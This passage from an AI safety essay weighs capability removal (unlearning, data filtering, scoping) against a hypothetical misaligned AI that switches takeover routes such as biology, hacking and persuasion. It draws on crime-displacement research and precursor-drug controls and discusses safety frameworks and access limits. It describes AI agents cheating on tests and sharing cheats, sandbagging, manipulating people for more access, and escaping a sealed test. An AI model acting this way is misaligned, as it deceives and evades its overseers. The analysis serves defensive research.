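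Some displacement probably went unnoticed. An offender who switches from burglary to internet fraud may disappear from the local figures, and shops report few of the thefts they suffer. This seriously weakens a comparison with AI, because an AI might prefer the routes that people are worst at monitoring. A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covered 43 studies of larger areas, where offenders would have to go further to escape notice. It also found that displacement was uncommon, but studying a larger area does not help detect new crimes that leave no record.

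In several cases, people gave up instead of switching to another method. After cash machines in New York and Los Angeles became more secure in the early 1990s, researchers found fewer crimes at the machines and no sign of a move to bank robbery. New identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden without an apparent rise in other crimes. When policing and street closures disrupted a street prostitution market in London, few of the women seem to have moved to other areas. Many had been doing it because it was an easy way to make money, and they stopped when it was no longer easy.

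### A drug market without its ingredients

In mid-1995, the US government disrupted the supply of chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%.

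Most of these effects did not last. The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within eighteen months. In the terms used for AI, this was mainly recovery, because the market was supplying the same drug again. It is less clear how many users had switched to other drugs in the meantime. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially. This could be because users switched to another drug that led to similar crimes, or because methamphetamine had never caused much of that crime.

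The disruption was large because a few suppliers provided most of the chemicals. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia's warning that governments may find it hard to disrupt the supply of cocaine or heroin in this way, since their sources are less centralised. A 2003 editorial in *Addiction*, *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, describes research on four American rules of this kind. The rules from 1989, 1995 and 1997 each led to a sharp fall in hospital admissions, while the fourth was badly targeted and failed. Blocking a shared ingredient could therefore work more than once, even though suppliers kept finding ways round the rules.

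Later American rules restricted ordinary cold medicines that contained the ingredients. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that these rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. However, the number of laboratories does not measure the supply of the drug, since a few large laboratories can replace many small ones.

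The Czech Republic had many small producers when it introduced similar controls. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* reports that organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved in the market, and that the rules were not necessarily effective in reducing the trade or the number of poisonings. The producers best able to adapt may have gained from the controls. Removing a domain from AI models could have a similar side effect if it eliminated only the weaker threats and left the AIs that were good at finding alternatives.

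### What makes substitution partial

How committed people are seems to strongly affect whether they switch methods. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing observes that career criminals are more likely than opportunists to carry on after losing a method, and that people who steal for money are more likely to look for another source of it than people who act out of emotion are to look for another outlet. It gives the example of a casual shoplifter, an opportunist who would be unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one had improved its security. Terrorists have usually accepted enormous personal risks for a cause, which may be why they switched so much more completely. AI agents also seem to have been easier to divert when they had an acceptable alternative, such as flagging a task or asking for help.

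Even a committed offender may lack a good alternative. Most offenders learn their methods from friends and experience, and tend to stick to the places and techniques they know. A thief who specialises in cash machines would need different skills, and probably a gun, to rob a bank. Learning takes time, so crime falls for a while even if the thief eventually succeeds. The terrorists could switch more easily, because a group that can organise a hijacking already has weapons, recruits, false papers and practice at secrecy that are also useful for a kidnapping.

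Blocking something also has a larger effect when more of the possible methods depend on it. Hidden tests defeated nearly every way of cheating, and a shortage of one group of chemicals affected methamphetamine producers all over the United States. Metal detectors blocked only attacks that involved carrying weapons through an airport. But the drug market shows that blocking a shared input gives lasting protection only if nobody can find another source of it, though even eighteen months of protection is useful if defenders use the time well.

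### How an AI may differ

A misaligned AI that sought power would probably be more persistent than most of the offenders in Guerette and Bowers's review. Many of them stole or vandalised because it was easy, while this AI has a long-term goal by assumption. The review's low rate of displacement would then understate the risk of the AI switching methods, and the terrorism studies would be the better guide. However, the AI might be less committed than a terrorist and give up when its work became harder and riskier, as many of the women in London did.

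Of the differences between AI systems and people, breadth of skill gives the strongest reason to doubt that removing a capability would work. A burglar may know one or two ways of making money illegally, but a general AI model has been trained on text about almost every trade and can already program, write persuasively and plan, so it would have less to learn before it could switch. Its skills are still uneven, though, and a system can lose half or more of its success when it loses something its other skills cannot replace, as the robot agent in *EvoTER* did.

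An AI could also switch methods much faster than people did in the methamphetamine market, which took months to recover. Coding agents usually needed fewer than ten steps to recognize that their approach was blocked, and an AI might likewise change its plan within minutes of finding that it knew no virology. It would gain less speed on routes that depend on laboratories, factories or human recruits, because the physical work and the people involved would still take time.

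Finally, AIs can share what they find. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, so many agents could use one agent's discovery without having to repeat it. But the spread had limits. When a fresh agent took over a new problem with only its predecessor's notes, 39% cheated if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

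## What would make capability removal useful against a misaligned AI?

Developers could remove one domain from a model, several domains, everything the model does not need for its job, or knowledge that an AI would use on every route. The earlier example helps compare the benefits and drawbacks of these designs. In it, an AI has five closely matched routes and tries only the best one: biology at 0.10, hacking at 0.08, persuasion at 0.05, money at 0.03 and human helpers at 0.02.

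### Removing one domain or several

Removing knowledge of virology would still leave hacking, at 0.08. Few customers need that knowledge of virology, but some of them develop vaccines or watch for new diseases, so removing it would slightly weaken society's defences against pathogens.

Removing hacking as well would sacrifice far more of the model's value. If developers kept the model's programming skills, hacking might still be its best route, at 0.056. If they gave up programming too and closed the hacking route completely, the AI would turn to persuasion, at 0.05. That model would be hard to sell and could not help anyone find or fix flaws in their software. This second removal would lower the risk by slightly more than the first did.

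### Scoping a model to its job

In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), Stephen Casper argues that a model used for high-stakes work should know only what it needs for that work. He calls this scoping. Developers can scope a model actively, by removing a list of unwanted abilities, or passively, by training it so that it keeps only the abilities they want.

Passive scoping suits the problem of route substitution because developers do not have to list the routes. Casper mainly argues that developers cannot foresee every way a model might fail, or bring out every failure in testing. A model that lacks abilities outside its purpose may be safe from some failures nobody thought of. Among other methods, he suggests compressing a large model so that it keeps its performance only on chosen tasks, which tends to weaken its other abilities. When he wrote, researchers had not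 systematically tested this as a way of scoping.

How much scoping helps depends on the job. A translation service does not need virology, hacking, or the ability to plan long projects. Its best remaining route might be persuasion, with perhaps a 0.02 chance of success. A programming assistant scoped just as strictly would keep most of the skills that hacking requires, so hacking would still be its best route, with a chance close to 0.08. Casper accepts that many systems need broad abilities and says he is not arguing for only very narrow AI. But a broader job leaves fewer capabilities that can be removed, and companies especially want AIs that can do many jobs.

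Thomas Kwa, commenting on Casper's essay, suggested instead first removing the capabilities that make it hard to limit the damage an AI could do, such as the ability to improve itself, escape, or change its own ultimate goals. An AI that could not escape could still do harm through the computers and people it already had access to, but its developer could switch it off. Being able to switch it off would weaken several routes at once, since an AI that wants lasting control needs to stay running whichever route it takes.

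Kwa thought it seemed possible to remove abilities such as programming, even though they are more than lists of facts. But the abilities he would remove first are hard to separate from valuable ones. Escape draws on hacking skills, and self-improvement draws on AI research skills, which AI companies want for their own work.

### Removing knowledge that every route uses

An AI could deceive its developers more easily if it knew who they were, how they monitored it and where its copies ran. Roger's list of knowledge to remove includes such facts about the AI's situation. Some researchers also study filtering out text about developers' safety measures so that a model would know less about how to evade them.

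Suppose that removing all this halved the AI's chance of success on every route. Its best route would still be the biological one, but its chance there would be only 0.05. This would lower the risk as much as removing both virology and programming, and customers would hardly notice, since few of them need a model to have information about its developer's security.

Halving every route is a generous assumption. The missing facts would matter most to an AI trying to escape or to manipulate its supervisors, and less to one that had already escaped. An AI working inside the company could also learn many of them from the documents and messages it reads for its job. The developer would also lose some help with defence, because a model that knows nothing about how people monitor AI systems cannot suggest better ways to do it.

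| What developers remove | Best remaining route | Residual share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | Hacking, 0.08 | 0.8 | Less help with vaccines and disease surveillance |
| Virology and hacking, keeping programming | Hacking, 0.056 | 0.56 | Also less help with securing software |
| Virology, hacking and programming | Persuasion, 0.05 | 0.5 | No programming at all |
| Everything a translation service does not need | Persuasion, 0.02 | 0.2 | Little use for anything except translation |
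| Everything a programming assistant does not need | Hacking, 0.08 | 0.8 | Little use for anything except programming |
| Facts about the AI's own situation | Biology, 0.05 | 0.5 | Less help with monitoring and securing AI systems |

Developers could combine these designs. Removing virology as well as facts about the AI's situation would leave hacking at 0.04, for example.

The costs are easier to measure than the benefits. Casper proposed testing a removal method on a grid, in which researchers remove one subject at a time and then test the model on all of them. A commenter suggested turning the grid into a single score. For multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing scores 0.25, the strength of the removal is

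S = min((1 − x)/0.75, x/0.25)

where x is the model's score on the removed subject. S is 1 when the model does no better than chance. It falls again below chance, because a model that does worse than guessing probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. If the model's score on another subject falls from a to b, the share of knowledge it keeps there is

R = (b − 0.25)/(a − 0.25)

The overall score is S × R, averaged over all subjects. If a model scores 0.34 on virology after removal, S is 0.88. If its chemistry score falls from 0.80 to 0.69, R is 0.8, and the product is about 0.70.

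A method could get a perfect score on this grid and still do little against a misaligned AI, because the score is higher when the model keeps every other subject, including ones the AI could use instead. A better grid would also test how well the model could pursue a harmless stand-in for each route after each removal. The highest result in each row would show how well the model could still do using its best remaining route.

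The defensive help lost by removing a capability is hard to include in such a score. One commenter on Casper's essay compared a model that has learned only harmless information to a rabbit, which cannot defend itself against predators. Another pointed out that deceiving people and recognising deceit are separate skills, but said they overlap so much that it is hard to see how a filter could make a model worse at deceiving without also making it worse at recognising deceit. A model that had never read about manipulation might be worse at manipulating people, but also worse at noticing when another AI was doing it.

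### Claiming that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe

*Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* describes three types of argument that a company can use to show that the risk from its model is acceptable. The company can argue from its safeguards, from the model's motives, or from the model's inability, meaning that the model lacks the capabilities it would need to cause a catastrophe. An inability argument is attractive because it works even if the model is misaligned.

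A claim about one kind of misuse can be narrow. To show that a model gives beginners no meaningful help with making a biological virus, a company needs to test only how much the model helps them do that. The claim can be true even if the model is excellent at hacking.

The claim that a misaligned model could not take over has to cover every route, including any that nobody has thought of. Suppose a company is 90% sure, for each of the five routes, that its model would fail. If the five judgements are independent, the company can be only 59% sure that the model would fail at all of them (0.9⁵). To be 95% sure overall, it would need to be about 99% sure of each. The judgements would probably not be independent, because a company that underestimates its model at one thing may underestimate it at others. That could raise the overall figure to at most 90%.

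A quicker way to make the argument is to show that the model lacks something every route requires. A model that cannot carry out a long project without making serious mistakes would probably fail at both hacking and a biological attack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses this kind of argument. The first claim in its case about misalignment is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and secrecy is useful on every route.

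Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It is still good evidence that safety now depends heavily on the models' lack of capability, since the reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion while doubting much of the rest of its case.

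This kind of safety disappears as models improve, unless something else replaces it. It is also getting harder to demonstrate. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success.

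By November, even that kind of reassurance looked weaker. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). On 10 November, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A document about its newest model, dated the day before, said that model probably had not met it. Doubling the pace of AI progress is very different from being able to take over, but it means any argument from inability may have to be replaced sooner.

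Removing capabilities would help such arguments last longer in one respect. A misaligned AI might do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so a low score does not prove inability. Carlsmith suggests also predicting what a model can do from its training data. If developers know that this data contained almost nothing about virology, they have evidence of the model's ignorance that does not depend on whether it tries its best on a test. But this evidence covers only the filtered domain. To sustain the whole argument, developers would have to hold back some skill that every route to harm requires, such as managing long projects, which is one of the skills they are working hardest to improve.

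### Thresholds for separate domains

AI companies specify in their safety frameworks which capabilities call for stronger protection. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, has a table of capability thresholds with a set of measures for each. The August risk report describes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

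OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement separately. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra also covered only one domain, hacking. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had separate levels for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also had levels for a model's ability to work out its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. These last levels come closer to measuring a step shared by different routes to harm, because an AI could use that ability on any of them.

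Thresholds of this kind make sense for human misuse, where a company can answer a danger in biology with safeguards on biology. They are less suited to a misaligned AI. If sᵢ is a model's score in domain i and tᵢ is the threshold there, the framework calls for stronger safeguards only when

sᵢ ≥ tᵢ for at least one i

A model at 90% of the threshold in every domain would not cross any threshold, but it might be more dangerous than a model that had crossed one and was poor at everything else. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, point out that individual thresholds do not usually account for how capabilities add up. They also found no agreement among researchers about which capabilities an AI would need to escape human control, what smaller skills make up each one, or how much of each would be dangerous. Setting a combined threshold would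 require answers to all of these questions.

Anthropic comes closest to assessing the routes together. Its August report treats misalignment as a separate source of risk, alongside automated research and weapons, and assesses several specific pathways before reaching an overall judgement. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic also treated a threshold in one domain as a warning about misalignment in general. Once a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain what it had done about them. This is sensible because a model that can do such work has many of the general skills that any route requires.

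But assessing a list of pathways and then the total doesn't test whether a model can use one skill to make up for lacking another. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for deciding that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own to include in its core threat models. Anthropic could still count hacking by its own models as part of the misalignment risk. Even so, the danger a domain poses on its own is a poor guide to its importance here, because hacking can help with every other route.

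### Limiting what an AI can reach

Stix and colleagues propose a way to reduce the risk without first settling which capabilities are dangerous. They look at three things outside the model. Its deployment context is the job it does and where it does it. Its affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access, an email account or a way to run code. Its permissions are what people have authorised it to do with those affordances.

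The same model can be fairly safe in one use and dangerous in another. Stix and colleagues compare an AI that transcribes old documents for an army with one that helps choose the army's targets. They treat military operations, critical infrastructure and AI research as high-stakes contexts, and they would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. For other uses, they would give an AI only the affordances and permissions its task requires. For example, an AI that handles a company's correspondence might need an email account, but it could be allowed only to write drafts for a person to check and send.

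Restricting an AI's access resembles Casper's scoping, except that it limits what the AI can reach instead of what it knows. This makes it well suited to countering route substitution. Cutting off internet access makes it harder for an AI to hack outside computers, persuade strangers, earn money or hire helpers, and developers do not need to guess which of these it would try. Restricting access also costs much less than training a new model, and people can restore the access when a task needs it.

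People can also restore an AI's access when they should not. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced AIs might manipulate people into giving them more affordances or permissions, and that companies will be under economic pressure to grant them anyway. An agent without internet access or authority to act is much less useful, and developers face the same problem when they remove general skills. Restrictions can also fail by mistake, as when Anthropic's models reached the open internet from a test meant to be sealed off.

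Removing knowledge and limiting access could back each other up, because gaining access does not by itself restore the knowledge that was removed. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of getting onto the internet and a 10% chance of recovering its lost virology. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 1%. But an AI with internet access can look virology up. If it then recovered what it needed half the time, the chance of both would be 5%. Circuit breaking could lower that chance.

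### Combining removal with outside defences

Whether an AI can disempower humanity also depends on the countermeasures it faces. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs are too weak to disempower humanity, given these countermeasures, but strong enough to greatly improve humanity's ability to deal with problems, including AI safety. Better countermeasures would therefore let people safely use more capable AIs. He compares the two main kinds of protection to a prison's guards, who notice bad behaviour, and its bars, which work whether or not anyone is watching.

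The best protection differs between domains. Virology is easier to separate from a model's other skills than hacking is, so developers might filter out virology but leave the model its programming skills and repair the software it might attack. Suppose a virology filter lowers the AI's chance of succeeding by the biological route from 0.10 to 0.01, and a large software repair programme halves its chance of succeeding by hacking.

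| Measure | Biology | Hacking | Persuasion | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Virology filter only | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Software repair only | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Alone, the filter lowers the risk by 0.02 and the software repair does not lower it. Together they lower it by 0.05. Each measure lowers the risk more when the other is in place, because the route the AI would switch to is also harder. A developer that judged each measure separately would conclude that software repair was useless and the filter not much better. Using both might also deter an AI that would try only if its chance of success were above 0.05.

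Removing hacking skills can even hinder defence, because developers could use those skills to fix software flaws. If a model has a 0.08 chance of succeeding by hacking, lowering its skill by 30% would reduce that chance to 0.056. Keeping the skill and using it to fix flaws would reduce the chance to 0.04 if the fixes halved it. That favours keeping the skill, but only if the AI can be trusted to report the flaws it finds and software owners install the fixes. Developers could check for unreported flaws by having a different model or human experts review the same code.

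Outside defences are also useful in domains where removal works well, since an AI may recover the removed capability. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. These checks work the same way whether an AI remembered the biology, looked it up or hired someone who knew it. Screening can also fail, for instance if a company skips it or a trusted customer places the order, so it works better as an addition to capability removal than as a replacement for it.

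Once both measures from the table are in place, persuasion becomes the AI's best route, and filtering can do little about that. The next step would have to change how people make decisions, such as by requiring several people to approve any increase in an AI's access and to confirm one another's approval without going through the AI.
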